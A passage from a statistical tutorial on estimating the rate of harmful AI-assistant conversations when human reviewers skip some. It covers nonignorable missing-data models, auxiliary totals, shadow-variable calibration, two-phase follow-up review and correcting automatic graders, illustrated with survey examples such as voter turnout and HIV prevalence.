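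| φ | Estimated harm rate | Harmful conversations that reviewers would have skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 90% |
| 1 | 17% | 98% |

The first estimate is close to the post-stratified 0.82% because both assume the judgments are missing at random. The second is more than three times the true rate of 0.95%, even though Andridge recommends φ = 0.5 as a reasonable single choice. The third would be correct only if reviewers had skipped 98% of harmful conversations while labelling most of the harmless ones.

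Later work on the model derived the response probabilities implied by each value of φ. Using Household Pulse as a test case, it found that values above 0.5 often imply unrealistic selection. This is a reason not to treat every value up to 1 as equally likely. But a firm limit of 0.5 would have been risky in the vaccine surveys, where the true φ was often near 0.5.

A range of φ chosen for one proxy also can't be reused for another. The true rate of 0.95% corresponds to φ = 0.87 with the illustrative proxy and to about 0.05 with the topic proxy, even though the reviewers behave the same way in both cases. A developer that uses the model to estimate the rate of a rare harm should therefore convert each value of φ into the share of harmful conversations that reviewers would have skipped, and discard the values that are implausible given the review records.

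## Modelling skipping that depends on harm

A developer has to choose the multiplier d by judgment because it can't tell from its labels how often reviewers skip harmful conversations. Survey statisticians can sometimes estimate the equivalent number. If they know the population total of the quantity people failed to report, they can work out how the missing answers must differ from the others.

### One known total for one more parameter

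Suppose there are only two groups of conversations, personal and other. *Multiple Imputation for Nonignorable Item Nonresponse in Complex Surveys Using Auxiliary Margins* (Akande and Reiter, 2020) counts the unknowns in a similar problem, with two yes-or-no variables, one of them partly missing. A full description takes seven numbers, three for how often the combinations of topic and harm occur and four for the chance of being skipped in each combination.

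The developer can read five numbers from its data: the share of conversations skipped, the share of personal conversations among the labelled and among the skipped, and the labelled harm rate in each group. It lacks the harm rate among skipped personal conversations and the one among skipped other conversations. In terms of the earlier formula for skipping, now with an interaction added,

Pr(skipped) = h(a + b × personal + c × harmful + e × personal × harmful),

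the developer has to fix two of b, c and e by assumption, unless it has more information.

| Assumption | Topic effect (b) | Harm effect (c) | Interaction (e) | Extra information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing at random | estimated | 0 | 0 | none |
| Topic affects skipping only through harm | 0 | estimated | 0 | none |
| Additive nonignorable model | estimated | estimated | 0 | total number of harmful conversations |

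"Nonignorable" means missing not at random. Keisuke Hirano and colleagues developed the additive model around 2000 for studies that follow the same people over time and lose some of them. A new random sample at the later date supplied the missing total. The other two rows are special cases of this model, so the known total determines how much of the skipping to attribute to topic and how much to harm.

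Sadinle and Reiter (2019), in *Sequentially additive nonignorable missing data modeling using auxiliary marginal information*, extend the model to many kinds of variables and totals. They write it as

λ[Pr(missing)] = α(x) + β(y),

where x stands for the recorded features, y for the value that may be missing, and λ for a function such as the log odds. Each independent known total pays for one coefficient in β. If analysts know only the average of y, they can estimate a single slope. If they know its whole distribution, β can take almost any shape. Neither case provides information about interactions between x and y, so the model leaves them out.

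Suppose a developer somehow knew that 95 of its 10,000 sampled conversations were harmful. Reviewers found 33, so the other 62 must be among the 4,000 skipped. If the model has no interaction between harm and topic, being harmful multiplies the odds of being skipped by the same factor in every topic. That factor must be about 1.28 to give 62 skipped harmful conversations, of which about 1 is technical, 10 are general and 51 are personal. The estimated harm rate for personal conversations rises from 4.0% to 4.7%.

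The overall rate of 0.95% was an input to this calculation. The model only divides the extra harm among topics, and that division depends on the assumption of no interaction. The data cannot refute this assumption, because an additive model can reproduce the observed data and the known total exactly even when the real mechanism is different. Sadinle and Reiter also warn that the total must be free of substantial bias from nonresponse or measurement error.

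### Voter turnout

Elections are a natural use for such models. Officials count the ballots, so the overall turnout is public, but researchers depend on surveys to learn how turnout differs by age or sex. Akande and colleagues built a framework for this situation, which they call missing data with auxiliary margins. It has two steps:

1. Specify a model that the survey data can support without any outside totals, such as one in which answers are missing at random.
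2. Add parameters that the known totals can pay for, and choose which parts of the model should get them.

There is a choice in the second step because surveys have both unit and item nonresponse. With two yes-or-no questions, Akande and colleagues count eight probabilities that the survey supplies directly. Their first-step model uses three parameters for the two answers, one for the chance of not taking part, and two per question for the chance of leaving it blank. The chance of leaving a question blank may depend on the answer to the other question, but not on the missing answer.

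Two known totals, one for each question, raise the number of parameters the analyst can estimate from eight to ten. Letting each blank depend on its own missing answer adds two parameters to the original eight, and letting participation depend on both answers adds another two, so the full model would need twelve. A total shows how many voters are missing altogether, but not how many of them refused the survey and how many skipped the question. The analyst can use both extra parameters for blanks, both for participation, or one for each.

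Akande and colleagues applied the framework to 11,846 adults in four southern states from the US Current Population Survey of November 2012. In each state, between 21% and 28% had not taken part, and the item nonresponse rate for the voting question was between 10% and 18%. One model, MD-R, used official turnout to let a blank answer depend on whether the person had voted. The other, MD-U, used turnout to let participation in the survey depend on voting.

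| Group | Official turnout | Complete answers only | MD-R (blanks) | MD-U (participation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 62.8% | 75% | 62% | 62% |
| Georgia | 59.0% | 73% | 59% | 60% |
| North Carolina | 64.8% | 77% | 65% | 64% |
| South Carolina | 56.3% | 73% | 57% | 56% |
| Florida, under 30 | – | 55% | 47% | 38% |
| Florida, aged 50–69 | – | 82% | 69% | 75% |

The models used the totals in the first four rows, so their close match there doesn't test them. The totals don't determine the estimates in the last two rows. In Florida, the gap in turnout between the two age groups is 22 points in one model and 37 in the other. Both fit the observed answers about equally well, with prediction intervals that contain 94% and 92% of the 64 observed proportions. Akande and colleagues lean towards MD-U, since people who don't vote also tend not to answer surveys, but they recommend reporting both.

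Their one outside check was the data firm Catalist's compilation of state voter files, which record who actually voted. In both models, the mix of voters by age and sex was very similar to the mix in those files. The files could not confirm turnout rates within each group, because they had reliable totals only for registered voters.

Some of the gap between survey and ballots may come from people who say they voted when they did not, which inflated turnout by around 6% in other election surveys. The models attribute the whole gap to nonresponse. Using a harm total would risk the same error. If the total came from a stricter grader than the one the reviewers used, the model would attribute the difference to skipping.

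### Later versions of the framework

The original framework requires a joint model of every answer and every reason for a missing one, which becomes unwieldy with many questions. *Imputation of nonignorable missing data in surveys using auxiliary margins* (Yang and Reiter, 2025) replaces much of that model with simpler steps. Standard software first fills in participants' missing answers. For people who did not take part, the method draws values for the questions with known totals, adjusting the probabilities until the weighted results come close to those totals. It then copies their remaining answers from a randomly chosen participant with the same values on those questions.

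In simulations, one run was about as accurate as the full model and took about 25 seconds instead of 1.8 hours. Yang and Reiter also used data on 2,926 people in North Carolina in 2018, of whom 913 had not taken part. They estimated turnout at 49.3%, close to the official 49%. A comparable method that ignored the official figure gave 56.1%.

In the simulations, using known totals for two questions also cut the errors in estimates for two yes-or-no questions without totals, from 1.6% and 2.7% to about 0.1% each. This worked because the remaining answers were missing at random among people with the same answers to the questions with known totals, meaning that nonrespondents in such a group did not differ systematically from respondents.

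Xu and Reiter (2026), in *Multiple imputation for nonresponse in surveys using design weights and auxiliary margins*, present a method for samples in which some people were more likely to be selected than others. It uses each person's actual design weight, whereas earlier versions of the method gave every nonrespondent the same weight. This would suit a developer that samples risky-looking conversations at a higher rate.

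One of their two methods starts with ordinary predictions for the nonrespondents and multiplies them by

f = (known total − weighted total among respondents) ÷ (weighted predicted total among nonrespondents).

If the harm total in the running example were known to be 95, f would be (95 − 33) ÷ 49 = 1.27, which is the true d. A developer that knew the total could therefore calculate d instead of having to choose it.

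Xu and Reiter drew 500 samples of about 7,000 people from US census data and removed answers so that nonresponse depended on sex and marital status. Using the totals for those two variables generally gave smaller errors than ignoring them. The 95% intervals tended to be wider than necessary, containing the true value more than 95% of the time, because the usual variance formula does not account for the known totals.

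### Harm has no published total

Harm has no official count like the one for voter turnout, which does not depend on who answers the survey. Usage totals cannot take the place of such a count because they describe topic, language or product, which the developer already knows for every skipped conversation. A topic total can identify a parameter linking topic to skipping, but the log already identifies that parameter. Harm therefore needs the stronger assumptions, such as being missing at random, that Akande and colleagues say are necessary for variables without totals of their own.

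If the developer ran Yang and Reiter's method with known totals only for topic, the method would give each skipped conversation the label of a random labelled conversation on the same topic. On average, this would produce the same estimate as post-stratification, 0.82%, but take much more work.

### Harm in the weights, topics in the totals

Without a harm total, the only remaining way to estimate the effect of harm on skipping is to assume that topic has no effect of its own. Kott and Chang (2010), in *Using calibration weighting to adjust for nonignorable unit nonresponse*, show how to do this with weights. Ordinary calibration uses the same features to explain who responds and to match known totals, but Kott and Chang allow different features for each. The features that explain response need to be known only for people who responded, so harm can be used to explain response and topic to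 match the totals.

*Calibration Weighting for Nonresponse that is Not Missing at Random* (Kott and Liao, 2017) uses the term "shadow variable" for a feature that helps match totals but plays no part in the response model. *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng, 2015) defines it as a variable that is related to the missing value but, among cases with the same missing value and the same other recorded features, is unrelated to whether the value is missing.

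Miao and colleagues give an example from a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Every child had a parent's report, but some teachers did not return their assessments, perhaps because of what they thought of the child. The parent's view probably resembles the teacher's, but it is unlikely to affect whether the teacher replies once the teacher's own view is taken into account.

A model with a yes-or-no shadow variable and a yes-or-no outcome has five unknowns and five equations. Three unknowns describe how the two variables occur together, and two give the chance of a response for each outcome. The equations have a single solution as long as the two variables are related. More detailed harm labels need more detailed shadow variables. A shadow variable with two topics, for instance, cannot identify a model with three grades of harm without further assumptions.

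### Two weights for the running example

Suppose, then, that reviewers skip conversations only because of harm. Every labelled harmless conversation gets one weight, w₀, and every labelled harmful one gets another, w₁. The technical and personal totals give two equations:

2,997 × w₀ + 3 × w₁ = 4,000

480 × w₀ + 20 × w₁ = 1,500

Multiplying the first equation by 20 ÷ 3 and subtracting the second leaves 19,500 × w₀ = 25,167, so w₀ is about 1.29. Putting that into either equation gives a w₁ of about 44. The 23 harmful conversations in these two topics then represent 1,013 out of 5,500, a harm rate of 18.4%. Weighting by topic instead gives 1.2%.

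A weight is one divided by the chance of being labelled, so these weights imply that reviewers labelled 77% of harmless conversations and only 2.3% of harmful ones. They also imply that 59% of all personal conversations were harmful, although reviewers found harm in 4% of those they read. The 59% figure is implausible, because people would probably notice harm that common without a sampling study.

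The absurd result comes from the assumption. Dividing each equation by the number of labelled conversations in the topic gives

sampled ÷ labelled = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) × labelled harm rate.

The model is thus a straight line through the topics. From technical to personal conversations, the left side rises from 1.33 to 3.00 while the labelled harm rate rises by only 3.9 percentage points, so the slope is 1.67 ÷ 0.039, or about 43. Reviewers may have skipped personal conversations because they were long, but the model has no term for length, so it treats the whole difference as an effect of harm. Since harm is rare even among personal conversations, harm can explain such a large difference only if reviewers skipped almost every harmful conversation.

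The general conversations provide a check, because the two weights were calculated without them. They predict 2,490 × 1.29 + 10 × 44, or 3,654 general conversations, but the sample contains 4,500. Chance is a poor explanation, since the gap is about five times the typical random error of the prediction. Other pairs of topics do no better:

| Totals used | Weight, harmless | Weight, harmful | Harm rate in those topics | Prediction for the third topic | Actual number |
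|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical and personal | 1.29 | 44 | 18.4% | 3,654 general | 4,500 |
| Technical and general | 1.18 | 157 | 24.0% | 3,700 personal | 1,500 |
| General and personal | 1.67 | 35 | 17.5% | 5,100 technical | 4,000 |

The calculation is possible only if we assume that topic affects skipping only through harm. We can use the third total to test this assumption, which fails here because the three rows do not give roughly the same weights.

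Some methods hide this failure by spreading the error across the totals. For cases with more known totals than parameters, Kott and Liao describe choosing the weights that bring the weighted totals as close as possible to the known ones. Minimising the sum of the squared gaps gives weights of 1.41 and 51 and an overall harm rate of 17%. None of the weighted topic totals matches its known total, and the one for the general topic is 486 conversations too low. A developer that saw only the final rate would not know that the totals don't match.

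Adding a parameter can also hide it. If personal conversations get their own factor, the model has three parameters for three totals and matches them exactly, so no total is left to test it. The estimated harm rate is then 33%, but harmless personal conversations have a weight of 0.48, which would mean that reviewers labelled 209% of them.

Passing the test would not prove the assumption either. If reviewers had labelled 68% of general conversations instead of 56%, with the same harm rate among the labelled ones, the third topic would have fallen on the line, and all the totals would have been consistent with an overall harm rate of about 16%. The test misses topic effects that rise linearly with the labelled harm rate, because it detects only departures from a straight line.

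### Choosing between topic and harm as the cause

With only two groups, there is no extra total to test the model against. *A few remarks on a small example by Jean-Claude Deville* discusses a survey of 300 men and 300 women about drug use in which half the sample did not respond. Two models fit the data equally well. In the first, the chance of responding depended on sex, at 40% for men and 60% for women. In the second, it depended on drug use, at 20% for users and 80% for others. The published response rates imply that about 22% of people used drugs under the first model and 50% under the second.

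The article recommends always calculating both sets of weights and comparing the results. It also suggests that a larger spread in the estimated response probabilities counts in a model's favour, because it means that people differ more sharply under that model. The drug-use explanation is better by that measure, with a variance of 0.09 against 0.01.

Following this second suggestion would be dangerous when estimating harm rates. For technical and personal conversations, the model based on topic has a variance of 0.034 and the one based on harm has a variance of 0.085, so the rule would select the harm-based estimate of 18.4%. But when the outcome is rare, a model in which skipping depends only on the outcome needs extreme probabilities to fit the totals, so a large variance is a warning sign.

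### Why a weak link magnifies small errors

Lesage, Haziza and D'Haultfœuille (2018), in *A cautionary tale on instrumental calibration*, explain why this type of weighting can go so wrong. They imagine a survey of household income in a large city, where response rates depend on income. The statistician knows the total floor area of all homes and uses floor area as the shadow variable. But people who live far from work are harder to reach at home and also tend to have larger homes. Floor area is then related to nonresponse for a reason other than income, which violates the assumption.

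Conversation length could play the same part as distance from work if reviewers with a quota avoid long personal conversations.

In a simple linear version of the problem, Lesage and colleagues show that the bias is proportional to

(link between the shadow variable and the other cause of nonresponse) ÷ (link between the shadow variable and the missing value).

The estimate divides by the strength of the link between topic and harm, so when that link is weak, even a small violation of the assumption can cause a large error. A weak link also makes the estimate less precise even when the assumption holds. Topic is only weakly linked to harm in this sense, because nearly all conversations are harmless whatever their topic.

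Suppose that harm does not affect which conversations reviewers label, but they label 60% of technical conversations and 57% of personal ones because personal conversations are longer. If the true harm rates are 0.1% and 4.0%, the two-weight method estimates that 8.9% of personal conversations are harmful. The three-point difference in labelling more than doubles the estimate. If reviewers instead labelled 63% of personal conversations, the weight for harmful ones would be −0.37, which implies a negative number of harmful conversations. Post-stratification by topic would be right in both cases.

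### Better shadow variables

A feature more closely tied to harm than topic is would reduce this magnification. One candidate is the flag from a safety filter that has run on every conversation, provided that reviewers cannot see it. Like the parent's report, the flag is a separate assessment of what the reviewer was asked to judge, and it exists for every case.

Suppose an invented filter flags about 60% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones in every topic.

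| | Sampled | Labelled harmless | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 157 | 60 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 9,843 | 5,907 | 13 |

Solving the two equations gives weights of 1.66 for harmless conversations and 2.87 for harmful ones. The 33 labelled harmful conversations then represent about 95, so the estimated harm rate is 0.95%, which matches the true rate. The flag works better than topic, which failed, because the labelled harm rate is 25% among flagged conversations and only 0.2% among the others. With topic, the model had to attribute a large difference in skipping to a small difference in harm rates.

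This estimate depends on the flag being linked to skipping only through harm. This assumption could fail even if reviewers never see the flag. For example, a filter may flag a violent short story that breaks no rule, and a reviewer may skip it because it is unpleasant. If reviewers had labelled only 45 of the harmless flagged conversations instead of 60, the estimate would have been 1.36%. Skipping those 15 conversations, out of 10,000, would have moved the estimate by 0.4 percentage points, as much as the error of the raw rate.

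The estimate is also less precise, with a standard error of about 0.2 points, compared with 0.145 for weighting by topic. Kott and Chang caution that their method needs large samples to be nearly unbiased, even when its assumptions hold. The 33 harmful conversations are a small sample, regardless of how many harmless ones there are.

A developer with more labels could solve for separate weights within each topic. Topic could then affect skipping in any way, and the assumption would apply only to the flag. The running example has only three harmful technical conversations, too few to support an estimate once they are split into flagged and unflagged. With so little data, the flag-based result is most useful as further evidence about which values of d are plausible.

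## Re-reviewing a random part of the skipped conversations

A pollster can't interview people who won't answer, but a developer still has the conversations its reviewers skipped. It can have some of them reviewed after all and measure how harmful they are. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this two-phase sampling for surveys in 1946. According to Carlson, in *Optimal Sampling Fractions for Two-Phase Sampling for Nonresponse in the Real World*, they adapted an idea that Jerzy Neyman had published in 1938. Interviewers try a cheap method on everyone, then a more expensive one on a random part of those who did not respond. For harm rates, the steps are:

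1. Review the sample as usual, and fix a deadline after which a conversation without a judgment counts as skipped.
2. Draw a random follow-up sample of the skipped conversations.
3. Get a judgment on every conversation in it.
4. Calculate (share labelled × labelled harm rate) + (share skipped × follow-up harm rate).

Earlier calculations assumed that 62 of the 4,000 skipped conversations in the example were harmful. A real developer wouldn't know that number, so set it aside. Suppose instead that the developer draws 400 of the 4,000 at random and the second reviewers judge 12 of them harmful, or 3%. The estimated harm rate is then

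0.6 × 0.55% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.53%.

The follow-up review raises the estimate to 15,300 harmful conversations in the week, from 8,200 after weighting by topic. Each follow-up conversation represents ten skipped ones, so the 12 harmful ones represent 120. If the judgments were missing at random, there would be about 49, so the multiplier d is 120 ÷ 49, or about 2.4. Allowing for chance in both rounds of labels, d could be from about 1.2 to 4.8. That range excludes 1, which is evidence that reviewers skip harmful conversations more often than harmless ones on the same topic.

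This estimate requires no assumptions about why reviewers skip conversations. Kim (2024), in *Statistics in Survey Sampling*, shows that it is right on average if the original and follow-up samples are both random and reviewers assess every conversation in the follow-up sample.

### How precise the estimate is

Leaving out a small correction for the size of the population, Kim's formula for the variance is

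V ÷ n + m × V₂ × (1 ÷ f − 1) ÷ n,

where n is the number of sampled conversations, m the share skipped and f the share of skipped conversations that the developer follows up. V is the variance of the harm label, which equals rate × (1 − rate), and V₂ is the same quantity among skipped conversations. The first term is the random error that would remain if reviewers judged every skipped conversation, and the second comes from following up only some of them.

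In the example, V is 0.0151, V₂ is 0.0291 and f is 0.1. The standard error is 0.35 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about 0.85% to 2.2%. The second term makes up 87% of the variance. With only 12 harmful follow-ups, the exact method used earlier for personal conversations is safer. It gives a range of 1.6% to 5.2% for the harm rate among skipped conversations and, if the labelled rate is held fixed, about 0.95% to 2.4% for the overall rate.

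Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018) warn in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* that the extra random error can outweigh the reduction in bias. If only 62 skipped conversations were harmful, as assumed earlier, an estimate from 400 follow-ups would have a typical error of 0.25 points, compared with 0.19 for weighting by topic. The developer would need roughly 700 follow-ups to match that accuracy. But if 120 were harmful, weighting by topic would give an estimate 0.7 points too low, and even 400 follow-ups would be much more accurate.

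### Dividing a review budget

In Carlson's example, telephone interviewers reach 500 of 2,000 people at $100 per interview. Visiting all of the other 1,500 yields 750 more interviews at $500 each, bringing the total cost to $425,000. Visiting a random third of them instead yields 250 more interviews and lowers the total to $175,000. The weighted response rate is 62.5% either way, but the effective sample size falls from 1,250 to 568.

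If drawing a case costs nothing and the answers vary equally in both groups, the best share of nonrespondents to follow up is

√(cost of a first-round answer ÷ cost of a follow-up answer).

Carlson shows that this share remains the best choice even when some follow-ups fail. With follow-ups three times as expensive, it is 58%. But harm labels vary far more among skipped conversations than among labelled ones, so a developer should use Kim's more general version:

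f = √[(c₀ + c₁ × (1 − m)) ÷ c₂ × V₂ ÷ (V − m × V₂)].

Here c₀ is the cost of drawing a conversation, c₁ that of a first-round judgment and c₂ that of a follow-up judgment. With c₀ at zero and c₂ three times c₁, the formula gives 1.3. A share above 1 is impossible, so the developer should follow up every skipped conversation and draw a smaller sample to pay for it. Each plan in this table costs as much as 7,200 first-round judgments:

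| Sampled | Labelled in first round | Followed up | Share of skipped followed up | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 400 | 10% | 0.35 |
| 8,000 | 4,800 | 800 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 6,000 | 3,600 | 1,200 | 50% | 0.21 |
| 4,000 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 100% | 0.19 |

Following up only some of the skipped conversations is better when a follow-up costs more than about five times as much as a first-round judgment. If it cost three times as much, the best share of skipped conversations to follow up would be about 86% even if the judgments were missing at random, because reviewers skip the riskier topics most often.

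If a developer has already reviewed 10,000 conversations and followed up 400, following up another 400 would cut the standard error of its estimate from 0.35 to 0.25 points. Spending the same money on 2,000 newly sampled conversations would barely change it.

Choosing follow-ups by topic also reduces the standard error. If skipped conversations are harmful 2.4 times as often as labelled ones in every topic, the best division of 400 follow-ups is about 220 personal, 145 general and 35 technical. This lowers the standard error to 0.28 points, provided that each follow-up is weighted by the number of skipped conversations it represents in its topic.

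All of these calculations use harm rates that the developer doesn't know in advance. The developer can start with a small follow-up sample and use the results to choose the next one. An ordinary confidence interval may then be wrong, because the early results influence which conversations reviewers see later. Kluger and Bates (2026) derive intervals that are valid in large samples for this kind of design in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*. For these intervals, each conversation's chance of selection must be known in each wave of sampling and must stay away from zero and one.

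### Second-round skips and late labels

The estimate of 1.53% assumes that the second reviewers judged all 400 conversations. *A note on the optimum allocation of resources* (2023) notes that a complete second round is hard to achieve in surveys. But a small follow-up sample allows more effort per case. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey with response rates of 27% and 39% in two states. The researchers drew 1,300 nonrespondents at random and got answers from over 90% of them, partly because of payments but mostly because of a shorter questionnaire. A developer could similarly give second reviewers more time and ask only whether the conversation meets the definition of harm.

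*Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) uses worst-case bounds for cases still missing after follow-up. In an experiment with 1,980 participants, 536 had not reported an outcome measured from 0 to 6. Following up with 100 of them narrowed the range of possible effects from 3.25 points to 0.91.

Suppose 40 of the 400 follow-up conversations remain unjudged and the other 360 include the 12 harmful ones. The harm rate is then between 1.53% and 5.53%. This range is a tenth as wide as the one without a follow-up, but still wide for a rare harm. If the 40 are harmful at the same rate as the other 360, the estimate is 1.66%, and if they are harmful at three times that rate, it is 1.93%. The developer still has to assume a harm rate for the unjudged conversations, but these now represent 4% of the sample instead of 40%.

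Reviewers may also later review skipped conversations outside the follow-up sample. Carlson says that such late answers cannot be used, because the follow-up cases already represent them. But survey managers dislike throwing data away. Thompson and colleagues write that at the US Census Bureau they count late answers as if they had arrived before the follow-up sample was drawn. They acknowledge that this causes bias and limit it by drawing the follow-up sample late.

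Statistics Canada uses late answers more carefully. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes two rounds of a survey in which only a random 75% or 50% of nonrespondents received telephone calls, while the rest could still answer online. The paper's estimator gives extra weight to late respondents in the called group, but less than if nobody in the other group had answered. In simulations, some bias remained even when everyone was called if the outcome depended on an unrecorded trait, such as being busy, that also affected response. A second review of conversations would have the same problem if it skipped some for the same reasons as the first.

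### Judging skipped conversations by the same standard

Second reviewers should not know which conversations a colleague skipped, because knowing may lead them to expect harm and read more strictly. If they wrongly judged one extra harmless conversation in every hundred follow-ups as harmful, the overall estimate would rise by 0.4 percentage points, more than the 0.33 points that all the labelled conversations contribute. The developer can mix follow-ups with already labelled conversations and hide which are which. Comparing the two judgments on each labelled conversation also shows whether the second reviewers apply a different standard. This check matters just as much if the second reviewer is an automatic grader.

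A second round doesn't help with conversations that nobody can judge, perhaps because an attachment is missing or the harm depends on facts outside the text. If 200 of the 4,000 skipped conversations are like this, they make up 2% of the sample and could raise the harm rate by as much as 2 percentage points. The developer should report their number and either give bounds or state that its rate covers only conversations that a reviewer can judge, because dropping them changes what the rate measures.

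Privacy rules can have the same effect. A conversation may reach its deletion date before the second round, or its user may withdraw consent. Fewer conversations disappear if the follow-up sample is drawn within days. But if a rule bars people from reading some conversations, a second round provides no information about them. Second reviews also expose sensitive conversations to another reader, and the budget formula doesn't account for that loss of privacy.

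### Recording why reviewers skip

Follow-ups can be more useful if the review tool offers a short menu of reasons for skipping a conversation. The developer should separately record whether the reviewer opened the conversation and for how long, since a reviewer may choose "no time" when the real reason was that the conversation was upsetting.

| Reason | Likely link to harm | Next step |
|---|---|---|
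| Quota filled, never opened | Weak among conversations on the same topic | Follow up a small share |
| Language the reviewer can't read | Possible, but mainly through language | Assign to someone who reads it |
| Closed after reading | Strong | Follow up all or most |
| Read, but undecided | Strong, because many are borderline | Get a second opinion |
| Deleted or impossible to open | Unknown | Report the number and give bounds |

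A Norwegian survey shows why it is risky to treat all missing cases alike. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) studied a survey about work during the COVID-19 lockdown for which government records also covered the people who did not take part. They found evidence of two kinds of nonparticipants, those who saw the invitation and declined and those who never saw it. The two groups differed from participants in opposite directions on earnings and employment. Existing methods for correcting the bias gave either very wide ranges or estimates far from the official figures.

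In the earlier example, reviewers never opened 3,000 of the skipped conversations and closed the other 1,000 after reading them. A random follow-up of 400 would contain about 300 unopened conversations and 100 closed ones. If 4 of the 300 and 8 of the 100 are harmful, the unopened conversations have a harm rate of 1.3%, close to the 1.2% expected if they were missing at random, while the closed ones have a rate of 8%. Nearly all the extra harm is then in the closed conversations, so they should get most of the follow-ups the next week, even though they make up only a quarter of the skipped conversations.

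Reason codes are useful even without a follow-up. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds for studies in which some results are missing for reasons related to the outcome and others for unrelated reasons, in unknown proportions. With reliable codes, the developer knows the proportions. If it treats the 3,000 unopened conversations as missing at random and assumes nothing about the other 1,000, the harm rate is between 0.7% and 10.7%. Without the codes, the bounds were 0.33% and 40.33%.

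### Assigning conversations to reviewers at random

Interviewers' personalities and attitudes affect how many people answer, according to research cited in *Effects of interviewers on response to income and wealth items* (2026). Reviewers probably differ similarly in how many conversations they label. Earlier, one thorough reviewer's labels narrowed the range of d. Random assignment also lets a developer compare whole groups of reviewers, because another decision-maker might have labelled a case that one left unlabelled, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains.

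Suppose two groups of reviewers each receive 5,000 of the sampled conversations at random. The first group labels 2,250 and finds 8 harmful. The second labels 3,750 and finds 25. If the second group labels everything the first would have labelled, its 1,500 extra labels account for 17 extra harmful conversations, a rate of 1.1%. Assuming the same rate for the conversations that even the second group skips gives an overall estimate of

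25 ÷ 5,000 + 0.25 × 1.1% = 0.78%.

This is about half the follow-up estimate. The assumption is doubtful because the conversations everyone skips may be the most upsetting. With so few harmful cases, the difference between the two groups could also easily be due to chance.

HIV surveys face the same difficulty. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* (Palma, Marra and colleagues, 2022) studies surveys in seven African countries, where 60% to 100% of people agreed to a blood test, depending on the interviewer. It uses these differences to model how HIV status affects consent. For Tanzanian men, the model estimated a prevalence of 7.9%, compared with 3.8% from weighting, and implied that about a third of the men who refused were HIV-positive. But versions of the model with different assumptions about how consent and infection are related gave only 4–5%. The study also could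 not rule out that the best interviewers had gone to the most difficult areas, and it recommends assigning interviewers at random.

Even with random assignment, a reviewer may find more harm because they apply a stricter standard, rather than because they skip fewer conversations. This problem is worse for harm than for HIV, because a blood test should give the same result whoever asks for consent, but two reviewers can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. The developer can check for this by giving every reviewer some of the same conversations. Without further assumptions, differences between reviewers usually give only a range for the harm rate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly reports only partial answers when a decision-maker, such as a judge, sees information that the data lack.

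The developer can also create such differences deliberately, for example by giving reviewers twice the usual time for a random half of the conversations. If the harm rate among labelled conversations then differs between the halves by more than chance would explain, skipping is related to harm. Dutz and colleagues used random payments in this way. Participation rose from 46% without a payment to 52% with the highest expected payments, and the answers also changed, which revealed bias. But the people who joined because of the higher payments differed from the nonparticipants even more than the other participants did. Reducing skips may therefore make the raw harm rate less accurate, even though it helps the developer detect the bias.

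### A check that needs no new labels

Before paying for a second round of review, a developer can test its weights against a logged total it did not use in the weighting, such as the share of conversations in which the model refused a request. Suppose the log shows refusals in 3.0% of all conversations, but the labelled conversations, weighted by topic, give 2.4%. The standard error is about 0.2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. This suggests that reviewers skipped conversations with refusals more often than others on the same topic.

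Dutz and colleagues could make a similar comparison because government records covered everyone in their sample. After they adjusted for many personal characteristics, participants' earnings and employment still differed from nonparticipants', and some common weighting methods made the bias worse.

If the refusal rate fails the check, the developer can add it to the weights, but then needs a different quantity for the next check. The developer should choose these quantities in advance, because if it tries enough of them, some will match by chance.

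Passing the check shows that the weighted conversations contain about the right share of refusals, but it is very weak evidence that the estimated harm rate is accurate. If 120 skipped conversations are harmful, weighting by topic misses 71 of them and in effect replaces them with harmless ones. Even if none of the 71 contained a refusal, this would change the estimated refusal rate by only about 0.02 percentage points, too little to notice. The refusal rate could therefore match almost perfectly while the estimated harm rate was about half the true one.

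A quantity more closely related to harm makes a better test. The safety filter in the earlier example flags 60% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. With 120 harmful conversations among those skipped, it would flag about 1.9% of all traffic, but the developer would predict 1.5% from the weighted labels. That gap is more than twice the standard error, so the developer would probably notice it, unless it had already used the flags in its weights. But if the harmful conversations that reviewers skip are mainly ones the filter misses, the two flag rates will match and the harm estimate will still be too low.

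## Using automatic graders on unlabelled conversations

A second round of human review can cover a few hundred of the 4,000 skipped conversations. An automatic grader, a language model or classifier that judges conversations for harm in place of a person, can cover all 4,000 and the rest of the week's one million conversations. Every conversation then has a grade, but some of the grades are wrong, so the developer has replaced a missing-label problem with what statisticians call a measurement-error problem. This is usually an improvement, because people can check a sample of the grades and count the mistakes.

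The exchange is incomplete if the grader refuses to grade some conversations, as the AI judge in Dahir's Somali test did. A developer should count those conversations as ungraded, not harmless.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Two numbers describe the mistakes of a grader that answers yes or no. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. They correspond to a topic classifier's hit rate and false alarm rate, so the same formula applies:

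flag rate = sensitivity × harm rate + false positive rate × (1 − harm rate).

Solving it for the harm rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

harm rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate).

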